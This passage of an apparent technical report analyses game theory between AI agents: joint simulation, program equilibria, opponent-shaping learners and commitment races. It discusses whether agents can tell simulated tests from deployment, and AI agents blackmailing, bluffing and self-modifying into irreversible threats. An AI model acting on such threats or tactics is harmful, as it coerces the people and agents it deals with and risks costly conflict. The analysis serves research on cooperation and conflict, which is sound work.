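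In chicken, the robots can respond to an offence by switching to the equilibrium in which the offender swerves and the victim goes straight. An offence by a copy then lowers the real offender's payoff by 2, so restraint holds if 2*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be at least 1/3. The thresholds for chicken and the dilemma are the same as in the repeated games. Chicken players still have reason to behave when the probability that they are real is as high as 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the dilemma.

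The lower threshold for chicken still depends on the offender submitting, which may be harder to arrange in a simulation. When the real A finds in the record that a copy of A drove on three levels down, it has to pull in and lose 2, even though the real A gained nothing from the offence and the real B lost nothing. If the two robots disagree about whether the copy's offence counts, the disagreement can cause a real crash.

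Permanent bullying is also an equilibrium in both the repeated game and the simulated version, whatever the value of *p*. B's copies could resist, but this would help B only if A's strategy responded to resistance.

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that, even in the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem also allows unfair equilibria that leave one player barely better off than under mutual defection. For games in general, they note that joint simulation could lead to outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. They still expect it to help in practice, because players have to hand over their decisions to agents that the computer can simulate, and players would normally do this only if they expected to gain.

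That answer is more convincing for the dilemma than for chicken. Two players who expect −1 each in the dilemma will both agree to a simulation that they expect to give each of them more. They could still agree to one that gives A nearly all the gain, but B would be no worse off than before.

In chicken, it depends on what the players expect without the simulation. If both expect the mixed equilibrium, worth −2/9 each, B can refuse any simulation in which it would have to give way every time. But if both already expect B to give way, A gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so A would agree only to a simulation in which B still gives way every time.

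### When the simulations have to stop

It also matters whether the simulation is recursive, meaning that the simulated copies can watch simulations of their own. If the computer always runs exactly one simulation and the copies in it have nothing to watch, every robot can tell whether it is real or a copy by checking whether its record is empty.

A single simulation of this kind can't resolve the dilemma. The real robots know that they can't be punished in a later round, so both drive on regardless of what their copies did, and both get −1.

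This report derives the chicken case from the same reasoning. The real robots again know that no round will follow, so they have to play one of the three equilibria of the single game, whatever the record contains. Mutual swerving isn't one of them, so the simulation can't sustain it even if both copies swerved.

But the real robots can use the record to decide which equilibrium to play. Suppose each copy chooses at random, with equal chances. If the choices match, A drives on and B pulls in, and they do the reverse if the choices differ. As long as one copy chooses at random, the choices match half the time whatever the other does, so neither copy can bias the lottery. Neither real robot gains by ignoring the result, since a robot told to pull in would crash if it drove on.

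The lottery prevents crashes, but with the running example's payoffs it gives each robot −1/2 on average, which is worse than the −2/9 from the mixed equilibrium. If going straight alone had a payoff of 4 instead of 1, the lottery would be better, giving each robot 1 on average compared with −2/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

A single simulation becomes more useful if the computer sometimes doesn't run it. A robot with an empty record then can't tell whether it is a copy or a real robot for which no simulation was run. Suppose both robots swerve when the record is empty and play the mixed equilibrium when it shows that both copies swerved. If it shows that only one copy drove on, that copy's original swerves and the other robot drives on. Under these rules, a robot that drives on with an empty record gains 1 if it is real but loses 16/9 if it is a copy. Both therefore swerve on an empty record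 if *p*, the probability that the simulation runs, is at least 36%.

When *p* is exactly 36%, each robot averages −0.08, much better than −0.22. A higher *p* lowers the average, because the robots can be certain to swerve together only when no simulation takes place, and at 100% the average is −0.22 again.

Any fixed limit on the number of simulations creates a known last round. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which the computer runs each further simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three. The resulting game is equivalent to four rounds with weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. In the prisoner's dilemma, the robots therefore defect in every round, as they would in any series with a known end. In chicken, they can swerve in the first three rounds and play the mixed equilibrium in the fourth, for an average payoff of −0.11.

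Real computers have limited computing power, so this difference matters in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the robots need a procedure in which a robot can never be sure that it is at the top. In chicken, they can benefit from a limited procedure, provided they accept the roles that the record assigns them.

### A joint view and faithful copies

Simulating the interaction is equivalent to repeating it only if both players see the same record. If each robot ran its own simulations with its own random numbers, A might think it was in round 3 while B thought it was in round 6.

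The players may not need a trusted computer to get a joint view. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) designed programs that produce the same effect on their own, provided they can all read the same random sequence. Each program reads the sequence until it finds a number below a small threshold ε, then simulates as many earlier rounds as there were numbers before that one. If the first number is below ε, the program acts without simulating any rounds.

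If the program doesn't stop, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. A program that receives a shortened sequence counts fewer numbers, so it calculates that it is in an earlier round. The programs don't need to communicate, because they all work out the round from the same numbers. The chance of stopping is ε at each step, so 1 − ε corresponds to *p*.

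Running this the obvious way would take far too long, since every program simulates every other at every level. But most of these simulations are duplicates, so programs that store and reuse each result can finish in a reasonable time. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for programs of this kind, with any number of players. They also prove that programs can't reach every outcome the folk theorem allows if they simulate each other with only separate random sequences.

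The copies must also be faithful, meaning that a copy of B chooses as the real B would if it saw the same record. If B's company gave the computer a well-behaved program and then sent a different robot to the lane, A would learn nothing useful from the record. When both randomise, a faithful copy can choose differently from the original, as long as they use the same probabilities.

Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which the copies are faithful by design. Alice and Bob are each willing to give a large sum to a charity if the other does too, but each worries that the other won't. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each, and each sends her a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on the two programs and pays out what the outermost run returns. The same programs run at every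 level, so nobody can replace one before the real decision.

### Why a simulated crash can deter anyone

The last condition is that the players can't tell whether they are in a simulation. This is easy to arrange in Cecile's case, because each program receives only a list of numbers that looks the same at every level. It would be much harder if the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts and send the money themselves, because Cecile would then need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Likewise, a delivery robot that uses its cameras to view the lane as it chooses needs a simulated lane that it can't distinguish from the real one.

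Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simulation could in principle fool an AI agent, because the agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulator can reproduce exactly. They are replying to the objection that no simulation could fool a conscious being, because simulated consciousness isn't the real thing. They also point out that developers already test many simple agents in simulations that the agents can't tell from deployment. They take the practical difficulty of building such simulations more seriously, and expect it to grow quickly as the agent interacts more with the world.

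Without this condition, the agents have no reason to treat a simulated crash as a warning. Suppose *p* is 0.9, the robots use the single deliberate crash as a punishment, and a copy of A drives on. Both robots are then supposed to drive on at the next level and return to swerving afterwards. A robot at that next level has a 10% chance of being real, so it loses 1 on average if it crashes. If it swerves instead, it loses 0.2 on average, but the robots then have to crash at the level above. That level has a 9% chance of being the real one, so the robot loses another 0.9 on average. Its total loss from swerving is therefore 1.1, and it prefers to crash.

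The robot prefers to crash even though it would lose 10 if the crash turned out to be real. That is why the opponent can learn something from the crash. A robot that accepts this risk in a simulation would also accept it in reality, because it can't tell the two apart.

Now suppose the robots always know which level they are on. The real robot then knows that it would lose 10 by crashing and that it won't be punished at any later level for swerving. Simulated crashes, like imagined ones, therefore give the opponent no reason to expect a real crash, however many are on record. Threatening to harm the copies wouldn't help either, since the agents in this model care only about what happens in reality.

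Between these extremes, partial detection makes restraint harder to sustain. The conditions below, also derived here, assume that each copy independently has a chance *d* of noticing that it is in a simulation, and that a real robot never mistakes itself for a copy. A copy that notices keeps swerving, since it can gain nothing by an offence. A robot that notices nothing becomes more confident that it is real, because a copy might have noticed. In the dilemma, restraint then requires *p*(1 − *d*) to be at least 1 − *p*. In chicken, if the offender yields after an offence, restraint requires 2*p*(1 − *d*) to be at least 1 − *p*.

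| Chance that a copy notices | Lowest *p*, dilemma | Lowest *p*, chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The threshold for Chicken is still lower, but the gap nearly disappears as detection improves. If copies always noticed, *p* would have to be 1, and the computer would never stop simulating.

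## Programs and learners that predict each other separately

Joint simulation needs a record that both players can see, and rival companies may not be able to arrange one. Each robot can still simulate the other's program separately, using its own random numbers, and act on the result. This can keep two robots from crashing, but it supports fewer outcomes than a shared record does.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

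In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game for them. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Researchers proposed this set-up in 1984 and then reinvented it several times. The early papers all present the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In chicken, this program swerves against an exact copy of itself and goes straight against any other program. Two copies get 0 each. A company that sends a different program against it gets −2 at best, because the opponent goes straight.

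In repeated chicken, a threat to keep crashing isn't credible, but a player who submits a program can't reconsider, so the threat only has to deter the opponent.

Exact matching is fragile, though. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2026), Oesterheld says that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Writing the same rule in the opposite order (defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate) also breaks it. If two companies' programs fail to match for reasons like these, each company gets −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken their robots crash and each gets −10.

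Programs that search for proofs about each other, such as FairBot, don't depend on the spaces and word order in each other's code. They can cooperate even if each gives up after checking all proofs up to some length. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBot defects when it finds no proof, so in chicken two FairBots crash if both their searches fail.

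### A program that copies what it simulates

A program can reward an opponent for swerving by running the opponent's program and copying its move. This works if only one player does it, but if both do, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, the program, which we will call the *copier*, cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

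When two copiers meet in chicken, each simulation may start another, but at every level the program has a probability ε of swerving without running a simulation. The program one level up copies that swerve, and so on up to the real robots, which both swerve. With ε at 1%, a chain contains 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the copier to tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy what the opponent did "last".

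Suppose company B sends a program that goes straight against the copier with probability *q*. The copier runs that program separately, so it goes straight with probability (1 − ε)*q*, whatever B's robot does in the lane. B gains 1 whenever it goes straight, loses 2 whenever the copier does, and loses another 9 when both do. Its average is therefore

*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q* − 9(1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 1/2, this is never above 0, so B does best to swerve and two copiers are in equilibrium. In the dilemma, the last term disappears but the limit on ε is the same. The same limit applies to two tit-for-tat players in a repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor.

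But permanent bullying is an equilibrium here too, with A sending a program that always goes straight and B sending one that always swerves. The companies now face the same disagreement earlier, when they choose their programs. The table shows a company's payoff in chicken from each of three programs when ε is 1%.

| Program sent | Against a copier | Against one that always swerves | Against one that always goes straight |
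|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | −9.92 |
| Always swerve | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Always go straight | −9.89 | 1 | −10 |

Against these opponents, a copier never does better than a program that always swerves, and it does much worse if the opponent always goes straight. A company that thinks it has a 5% chance of meeting an opponent that always goes straight expects to lose 0.5 by sending a copier and 0.1 by sending a program that always swerves. But if companies send programs that always swerve, a company can gain by sending one that goes straight. If copiers instead swerved only against opponents that never swerve, every company would have a reason to send such an opponent.

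The copier is much safer in the dilemma, where it gets −1.01 against a program that always defects, compared with −2 for always cooperating and −1 for always defecting.

Filan had a different complaint, that the copier cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. In chicken, it passes up the payoff of 1 it could get against a program that always swerves. Oesterheld replied that exploiting such a program may be unwise if a strategic opponent wrote it. The opponent might have picked it at random from a hierarchy in which one program always cooperates, the next cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on.

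With the payoffs used throughout, exploiting a program in this hierarchy gains 1 if the opponent sent that program, but loses 2 if the opponent sent the next one up, which responds by going straight. Exploitation therefore has no expected gain as long as the opponent sends each program at least half as often as the one below it. The hierarchy can't have a highest program, because nothing would punish exploiting it.

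### What separate simulation can't enforce

The copier can respond only to a single action by its opponent, so it can't play a strategy like Pavlov, which also depends on the player's own last action. It also can't use the punishment in which an offender swerves while the victim goes straight, because if A's simulation shows B going straight, A can't distinguish an offence by B from a punishment for A's own offence.

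A third robot makes things worse, because if every program runs both of the others, each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the chance that the simulations ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 1%, the robots have at most about a 1% chance of reaching a decision.

The paper's own programs avoid this because every simulation takes place in an earlier round. They can also use the whole simulated history instead of one action. But they need a shared random sequence to reach every outcome the folk theorem allows, because with private sequences a player that deviates can escape detection.

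Suppose B's program decides whether to go straight using one of its own random numbers, and uses the same one for every imagined round in a run. It then goes straight in every round in a share *q* of runs, and never in the rest. A runs B's program with different random numbers, so A also sees an offence in at most a share *q* of its runs, but these generally aren't the occasions on which the real B goes straight. As a result, most of the times A punishes B, B has not gone straight, and A usually swerves when B does.

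In the running game, this is still enough to deter B because, when *q* is small, B gains 1 by going straight while A swerves about as often as it loses 2 by swerving while A goes straight. If going straight alone yielded 4 instead of 1, with the other payoffs unchanged, B would gain 4 about as often as it lost 2, so occasionally going straight would benefit B whatever A did. B could average about 0.08 instead of 0 by going straight one time in twelve.

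More elaborate programs don't help. Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it and don't punish an opponent by never halting. In this version of chicken, no such programs can keep both robots swerving unless they share random numbers. With joint simulation, however, the threat that the offender will have to yield is enough to keep both swerving if the chance of a further simulation is at least 2/3.

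Separate programs can't share a lottery either. With the payoff of 4, a shared coin toss that decides who goes straight gives each robot an average payoff of 1. If the robots randomise independently, they can't both average more than 0.08. They can still reach the outcome in which A always goes straight and B always gives way, because it needs no simulation.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Companies may train their robots instead of writing the programs by hand. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), an early study, tested whether learners would discover something like the copier. Each learner adjusts four probabilities. One is the chance that it simulates the opponent, which can't exceed 99.9%. The others are its chances of swerving when it doesn't simulate, when it simulates and sees the opponent swerve, and when it simulates and sees the opponent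 go straight.

To work out what two such players do, Hutter adds up all the chains of prediction between them. Let *p*_A be the chance that A simulates B, and let *v*_A be the list of A's action probabilities when it doesn't. Let *M*_A be the table that turns a predicted action by B into action probabilities for A. A's overall probabilities, *w*_A, are then

*w*_A = (1 − *p*_A)*v*_A + *p*_A(1 − *p*_B)*M*_A*v*_B + *p*_A*p*_B(1 − *p*_A)*M*_A*M*_B*v*_A + …

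The opening term covers the cases in which A acts without looking. In the next, A simulates a B that acts without looking, and in the one after that, A simulates a B that simulates an A that acts without looking. Because long chains become steadily less likely, the series has an exact sum:

*w*_A = (1 − *p*_A*p*_B*M*_A*M*_B)⁻¹[(1 − *p*_A)*v*_A + *p*_A(1 − *p*_B)*M*_A*v*_B].

A learner can therefore calculate how a small change to its probabilities would affect its payoff without running a single simulation.

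The formula also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the rare cases in which a player acts without simulating the other. Suppose both robots simulate each other 99.9% of the time and copy the choice they predict. In the remaining 0.1%, A goes straight and B swerves. About half of all chains of simulations end with A and half with B, so each robot goes straight about half the time. Since the robots run separate chains, their real choices are independent and they crash in a quarter of meetings. In the running game, they average −2.75.

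Besides the lack of payoffs along the way, Hutter notes that the players, unlike those in a repeated game, can't respond to their own earlier actions and may have chains of different lengths.

### Anticipating how the opponent will learn

A plain learner changes its probabilities in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Hutter compared this rule with two that account for the opponent's learning.

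The rule called LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness, has A predict B's next learning step and choose its own step to suit. If θ_A and θ_B are the players' current settings and *V*_A and *V*_B their payoffs, A tries to increase

*V*_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇*V*_B).

Here ∇*V*_B is the direction in which B would change its settings to raise its own payoff. The look-ahead rate, η, determines how far A expects B to move in that direction.

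A has two reasons to act differently from a plain learner. It can *anticipate* B's step by preparing for where B will be. It can also *shape* the step, because B's best direction depends on what A does. Hutter illustrates shaping with a game in which a proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8. A plain responder always learns to accept the $2, since refusing leaves it with nothing. A LOLA responder may learn to refuse it, because a proposer who is refused often learns to offer an even split.

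The other rule, stable opponent shaping (SOS), is more cautious. It reduces the shaping part when that part would strongly oppose anticipation, or when the learners are near a point where plain learners would stop.

In Hutter's dilemma, each player gets 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 40 and the other player gets 0. The chicken game has the same payoffs, except that each player gets −30 in a crash. Going straight is the better action if the opponent goes straight less than a quarter of the time, whereas in the running game the threshold is a ninth. The learners started with probabilities close to 50% and took 1,000 learning steps at an actual learning rate of 1. Hutter ran 100 trials for each setting and varied the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to 100.

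In the one-shot dilemma, plain learners always ended up defecting, as did LOLA and SOS learners with very low look-ahead rates. At a rate of about 3, mutual cooperation was almost certain, and it remained the most likely outcome at higher rates. Learners gained nothing by looking further ahead than their opponents, so companies would have little reason to compete on look-ahead.

The cooperating learners ended up close to the copier but differed from each other. One rarely skipped the simulation, but often defected when it did. The other skipped it more often and was more forgiving. Plain learners that started near the copier drifted away after a few hundred steps. Against a copier that occasionally makes mistakes, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better because it avoids provoking retaliation. But as each player becomes less likely to retaliate, the other has less reason to cooperate.

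### The same learners in chicken

Two plain learners playing chicken settle into a pattern where one always goes straight and the other always swerves. Small differences in their starting points determine which one swerves.

LOLA learners with low look-ahead rates do the same. At some intermediate rates, mutual swerving becomes their most likely outcome. The results for two SOS learners did not differ significantly from those for plain learners at any rate Hutter tried.

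In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, looking further ahead than the opponent can benefit a learner. When an SOS learner with a look-ahead rate of 3 met one with a rate of 1, it moved towards going straight unconditionally, and the other learned to swerve. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The learner found this tactic without being programmed to commit itself, because a learning opponent gives way to a player that has stopped responding.

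Hutter then treated the choice of look-ahead rate as a game between the companies. The table gives the average payoff of the LOLA learner in each row against the one in each column.

| Look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

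Within the margin of error, a rate of 3 is best against every opponent. A learner with a rate of 10 looks too far ahead and gets nothing against one with a rate of 1, presumably because it expects the opponent to move much further than it will. If both companies choose the best rate, they average about 21, close to the 20 they would get from plain learners and well short of the 30 from mutual swerving. The same exercise in the dilemma gives both companies nearly 30.

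So learning to predict each other almost solves the dilemma but helps little in chicken. Hutter also ran the learners in ordinary repeated games with a discount factor of 0.99. In the dilemma, the results were similar to those with mutual prediction. In chicken, repetition produced more mutual swerving than mutual prediction did, over a wide range of look-ahead rates. This is direct evidence that separate modelling and repetition can lead to different results in chicken even when they lead to similar ones in the dilemma. The experiment doesn't isolate which difference between the two setups is responsible.

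These learners are very simple, with four probabilities each and complete access to each other's settings. The crash was also fairly mild. A player lost three times as much by crashing as it could gain by going straight, compared with eight times in the running game.

### How both learners can end up crashing

The worst results came from the originally published versions of LOLA and SOS. These versions use a linear approximation of the effect of the opponent's next step, while the results above use an exact calculation. With the approximation and a high look-ahead rate, both learners settled on going straight.

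A simplified learner that directly adjusts its chance of going straight shows how this can happen. Suppose both robots always go straight in the running game. Each robot's payoff would rise by 8 per unit decrease in its chance of going straight, so with a look-ahead rate of η, A expects B's chance to drop by 8η. If η is above 1/9, A expects B's chance to fall from 1 to below 1/9, and A does better by going straight against such an opponent. A therefore keeps going straight, and B does too because it makes the same prediction about A.

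Shaping makes the problem worse, because A also calculates that B will back off faster if A holds firm. SOS limits shaping but leaves in place the prediction that B will back off, which is enough by itself to keep both robots on course here. A plain learner would have avoided this, since it responds only to what B is doing now.

Researchers call this behaviour *arrogant* because each learner assumes that it can influence the other without having to adjust in return. The standard illustration is the tandem game, in which A picks a number *x* and gets −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x*, while B picks a number *y* and gets −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*. Each player is rewarded for a high number of its own, but both lose if the total is too large. Plain learners stop when the total reaches 1, for a combined payoff of 0. LOLA learners go further because each predicts that the other will lower its number. By Hutter's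 formula, LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 stop at a total of about 1.31, and their combined payoff falls to −0.82.

SOS learners avoid this, but Hutter found that a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner in this game. Two companies choosing between these learning rules would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both would be better off if they both used SOS than if they both used LOLA.

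### Does modelling the modeller help?

LOLA treats its opponent as a plain learner, which is false whenever the opponent also uses LOLA. Earlier work had suggested that this mistake causes LOLA's arrogance. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *COLA*.

An obvious remedy is to add more levels of prediction. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses second-order LOLA, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. If the predicted steps converge as the order rises, two learners at the limit predict each other correctly. Willi and colleagues call such a pair of learning rules *consistent*.

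The steps don't always converge as the level of modelling rises. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, if both players start from 0, a plain learner would raise its number by 2, a LOLA learner by 6, a second-order learner by 14 and a third-order learner by 30. Each extra level of modelling more than doubles the step, so the steps grow without limit.

COLA (consistent LOLA) avoids stacking predictions on predictions. It trains one neural network per player, which takes both players' current parameters and outputs that player's next update. Training reduces the difference between each network's output and the update LOLA would compute given the other network's output. When both differences are zero, each player's update correctly accounts for the other's learning, including the other's attempts to shape the player's own learning.

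Willi and colleagues proved that learners can predict each other correctly and still be arrogant. In the tandem game, consistent learners may move away from points where plain learners would stop. They also found more than one consistent pair of rules. With a look-ahead rate of 1 and the two numbers totalling 1, one pair raises both numbers by 0.5 while another lowers both by 4. If two companies trained their learners separately and arrived at different consistent pairs, each learner would still mispredict the other. The problem of choosing between equilibria would then apply to their learning rules instead of their actions.

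The paper tests chicken in an appendix. Each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1, so going straight is worthwhile only if the opponent does so less than 1% of the time. The players predict each other's learning but don't simulate each other's choices. At a high look-ahead rate, SOS and the linear version of LOLA crashed, while COLA swerved.

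LOLA's approximation looks like a more likely cause of the crashes than the failure to model an opponent's modelling. LOLA with the exact calculation also swerved, as did higher-order LOLA, even though both were extremely inconsistent at high look-ahead rates. At a rate of 0.5, Willi and colleagues measured an inconsistency of 643 for exact LOLA and 4,320 for fourth-order LOLA, compared with 0.03 for COLA. Chicken was also the only game they studied in which exact and approximate LOLA learned to behave differently.

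### When the program is a language model

Cooper and colleagues suggest that players in a program game could be people who write prompts for language models to carry out. The copier suits this case better than FairBot because it only has to run the other model, not prove anything about it. Running the model in the situation at hand may also be more informative than reading its prompt or asking it what it will do, because models often broke their announcements in the experiments on repeated games.

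Running a model takes a lot of compute, but ε doesn't have to be tiny. In the example game, two copiers are in equilibrium with any ε up to 1/2. With ε at 1/3, a chain contains two simulations on average, and a program that always went straight would still average −6.33.

A larger ε also limits the damage from mistakes, which matters because language models don't follow rules perfectly. Suppose two models always swerve when they act without simulating the opponent, swerve 93% of the time when their simulation shows the opponent swerving, and swerve 5% of the time when it shows the opponent going straight. The last two rates are close to how Claude Opus 4.6 responded to real actions in Affonso's cooperation games. Hutter's formula then gives the following results in the running game.

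| Chance of acting without looking | Average number of simulations | How often each goes straight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 54% | −3.14 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 11% | −0.23 |

With long chains, an unprovoked decision to go straight at any level tends to get copied up to the real robots. Two models that each look fairly cooperative would crash in 29% of their meetings. With short chains, they do about as well as players in the mixed equilibrium of a single game, but worse than two models that always swerve. Claude's rates come from games other than chicken, and a model might well be more careful when the prompt describes a serious crash.

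Learning rules such as LOLA are harder to apply to language models from rival companies. A LOLA learner needs to know its opponent's payoffs and internal settings, and how the opponent will update those settings. Companies usually keep this information private. Willi and colleagues mention an alternative, *model-free opponent shaping*, that makes no assumption about how the opponent learns. A player learns to shape opponents by learning how they change during training. In chicken, such a player could discover the same tactic as Hutter's SOS learner, going straight until the opponent has learned to swerve, without access to the opponent's code.

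## Commitments and threats between AI agents

A player that goes straight until its opponent has learned to swerve is threatening to crash unless the opponent gives way. The opponent gives way only if it believes the threat. In a repeated game, earlier crashes can convince it, but an agent that meets its opponent only once must give it some other reason to believe the threat.

### Blackmail

Linsefors drew up a payoff table for blackmail with the same numbers as her game of chicken. The victim's payoff comes first in each cell.

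| | Other doesn't blackmail | Other blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in if blackmailed** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Refuse** | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |

Blackmail doesn't match chicken exactly, as Linsefors acknowledged. A chicken player who goes straight against someone who swerves gains 1, whereas a victim who would have refused gains nothing extra if no demand comes. Against a fixed opponent, refusing is therefore never better than giving in, and is 8 worse if there is a demand. The only reason to be a victim who refuses is that a blackmailer might find out and make no demand.

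A commenter objected that the players in blackmail move one after the other. Once the victim has refused, the blackmailer loses 10 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it. A blackmailer who cares only about the payoff will drop it, so the threat isn't credible in the strict sense. Linsefors agreed, but replied that people can still make threats that others believe, and that this is what matters. She also thought the order of moves makes no difference when players choose complete policies in advance, such as "refuse every demand" or "carry out every threat".

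Linsefors's table leaves out the option of dropping a refused threat, so it describes only blackmailers who have already bound themselves. It also covers only threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out. If you would gain from doing something that hurts me and ask for compensation not to do it, Linsefors considers that closer to a trade. A reader asked about a case where you demand 90 not to do something that would gain you 1 and lose me 100. Linsefors would split this into a trade at some lower price and a threat to call off the trade unless I pay more. Calling it off would hurt both of us, so that part is again a game of chicken.

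### A costly record or readable code

A blackmailer who will face many more victims can have a good reason to carry out a threat. Suppose all later victims give in if she carries it out and refuse if she drops it. She loses 10 now by carrying it out and gains 1 in every later round, so doing it is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 10/11. The threat is then credible even in the strict sense. But a blackmailer with no record has to build one, just as the robot with a new lane might have to crash twice before newcomers gave way.

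In a single meeting, the blackmailer has no record of carrying out threats and no later victims to impress. The victim can still believe the threat if he can read or run the blackmailer's program and see that it carries out its threats when victims refuse, whatever it predicts about him. If the program threatens only people it predicts will give in, he can avoid the threat by predictably refusing.

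| | Repeated play | Iterated modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim can check | Past threats and crashes | The program or reasoning that will decide |
| Why the threatener would follow through | Later opponents will respond to it | It can no longer do anything else |
| Cost of becoming believable | Possibly several crashes | Little, if the victim looks |
| What the victim still doesn't know | What the threatener will do in new situations | Whether this program will really make the decision |

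Bluffing is part of how reputation works. An ordinary robot can crash every time a stubborn one would, and their records will be identical until the ordinary robot backs down. But an opponent who can read the robot's whole program can see in advance that it would back down.

When inspection is imperfect, improving it exposes more bluffers but makes the remaining ones more convincing. In Linsefors's game, a victim should give in if the chance that the blackmailer will follow through is above 1/5. Suppose 1% of blackmailers have really committed and the rest are bluffing. If inspection exposes 95% of the bluffs, about 17% of the threats that pass are real, so the victim should refuse. If it exposes 97%, about 25% are real, so the victim should give in.

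At present, AI agents may have little that others can inspect to check their commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni lists commitment abilities that they might develop, including fine-tuning that changes an agent's goals and interpretability tools that let others check a commitment. An agent whose program others can read may still be able to escape its commitment. One reader of the commitment-race argument below imagined an AI that throws away its steering wheel but has a friend ready to fit another. A company that can update its robot overnight can undo the robot's commitment in the same way.

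Code also influences only opponents who look at it, whereas a robot learns something from being hit even if it wasn't paying attention. Another reader suggested that a driver could counter the steering-wheel tactic by wearing a blindfold, since his opponent gains nothing from a commitment he can't see. But if she commits because she expects him to look, they may crash.

### Racing to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that consequentialist agents may race to commit before they know enough to commit wisely. He uses *consequentialists* to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether somebody's malicious behaviour created their current options.

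Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore control the behaviour of an agent that commits later.

"First" here means first in logical time. Suppose company B finishes its robot in January and programs it to study each opponent and choose the best reply. Company A finishes its robot in June and programs it to drive on without studying anyone. When they meet, B's robot reads A's program and yields, so A committed first in logical time even though it finished its robot later. A would have won before its robot existed if B's designers had correctly predicted A's program in January and prepared their robot to yield.

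This is also how learning can weaken an agent. Someone deciding alone can't be made worse off by free information, because she can ignore it. But B loses because A expects B to look and respond. If A had known that B would drive on without looking, A would have done better to pull in.

We can treat the decision to look as a game of its own. Suppose each company either commits its robot to driving on without looking, or looks first and then gives the best reply. If only one commits blindly, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both do, they crash. If both look, neither finds a commitment, and we can suppose they play the mixed equilibrium for −2/9 each. Committing blindly is then better than looking if the other company has less than an 11/83 chance (about 13%) of doing the same. This choice is therefore also a game of chicken, with a threshold only a little above the original 1/9.

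Kokotajlo compares the commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. The total payoff grows as they continue, but each wants to be the one who stops. Agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each would rather commit a little before the others.

Defensive commitments can also lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, while the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

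These standards can conflict. Suppose two robots, A and B, share a lane that is open for 100 minutes a day. A can use at most 60 minutes and B can use all 100. If they don't agree, neither gets any. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50 minutes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 37.5 minutes and B gets 62.5. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 112.5 minutes, and each considers the other's demand unfair.

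### Would AI agents do this more than people?

Brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo gives five reasons, some stronger than others, why this shouldn't reassure us about AI.

The first is that an AI could make a drastic, permanent commitment by altering its code, which people usually can't do. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine that she had been able to commit to it. The argument is persuasive for simple programs but less so for language models, which often broke their own announcements in the repeated-game experiments and have no single line of code that someone could change to make them keep a promise.

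A commenter argued that an agent able to bind itself would hesitate to do so, because it would lose the flexibility to respond to what it learns later. Kokotajlo replied that agents do have to balance these considerations, but that the race pushes them to commit earlier than would be best for all of them.

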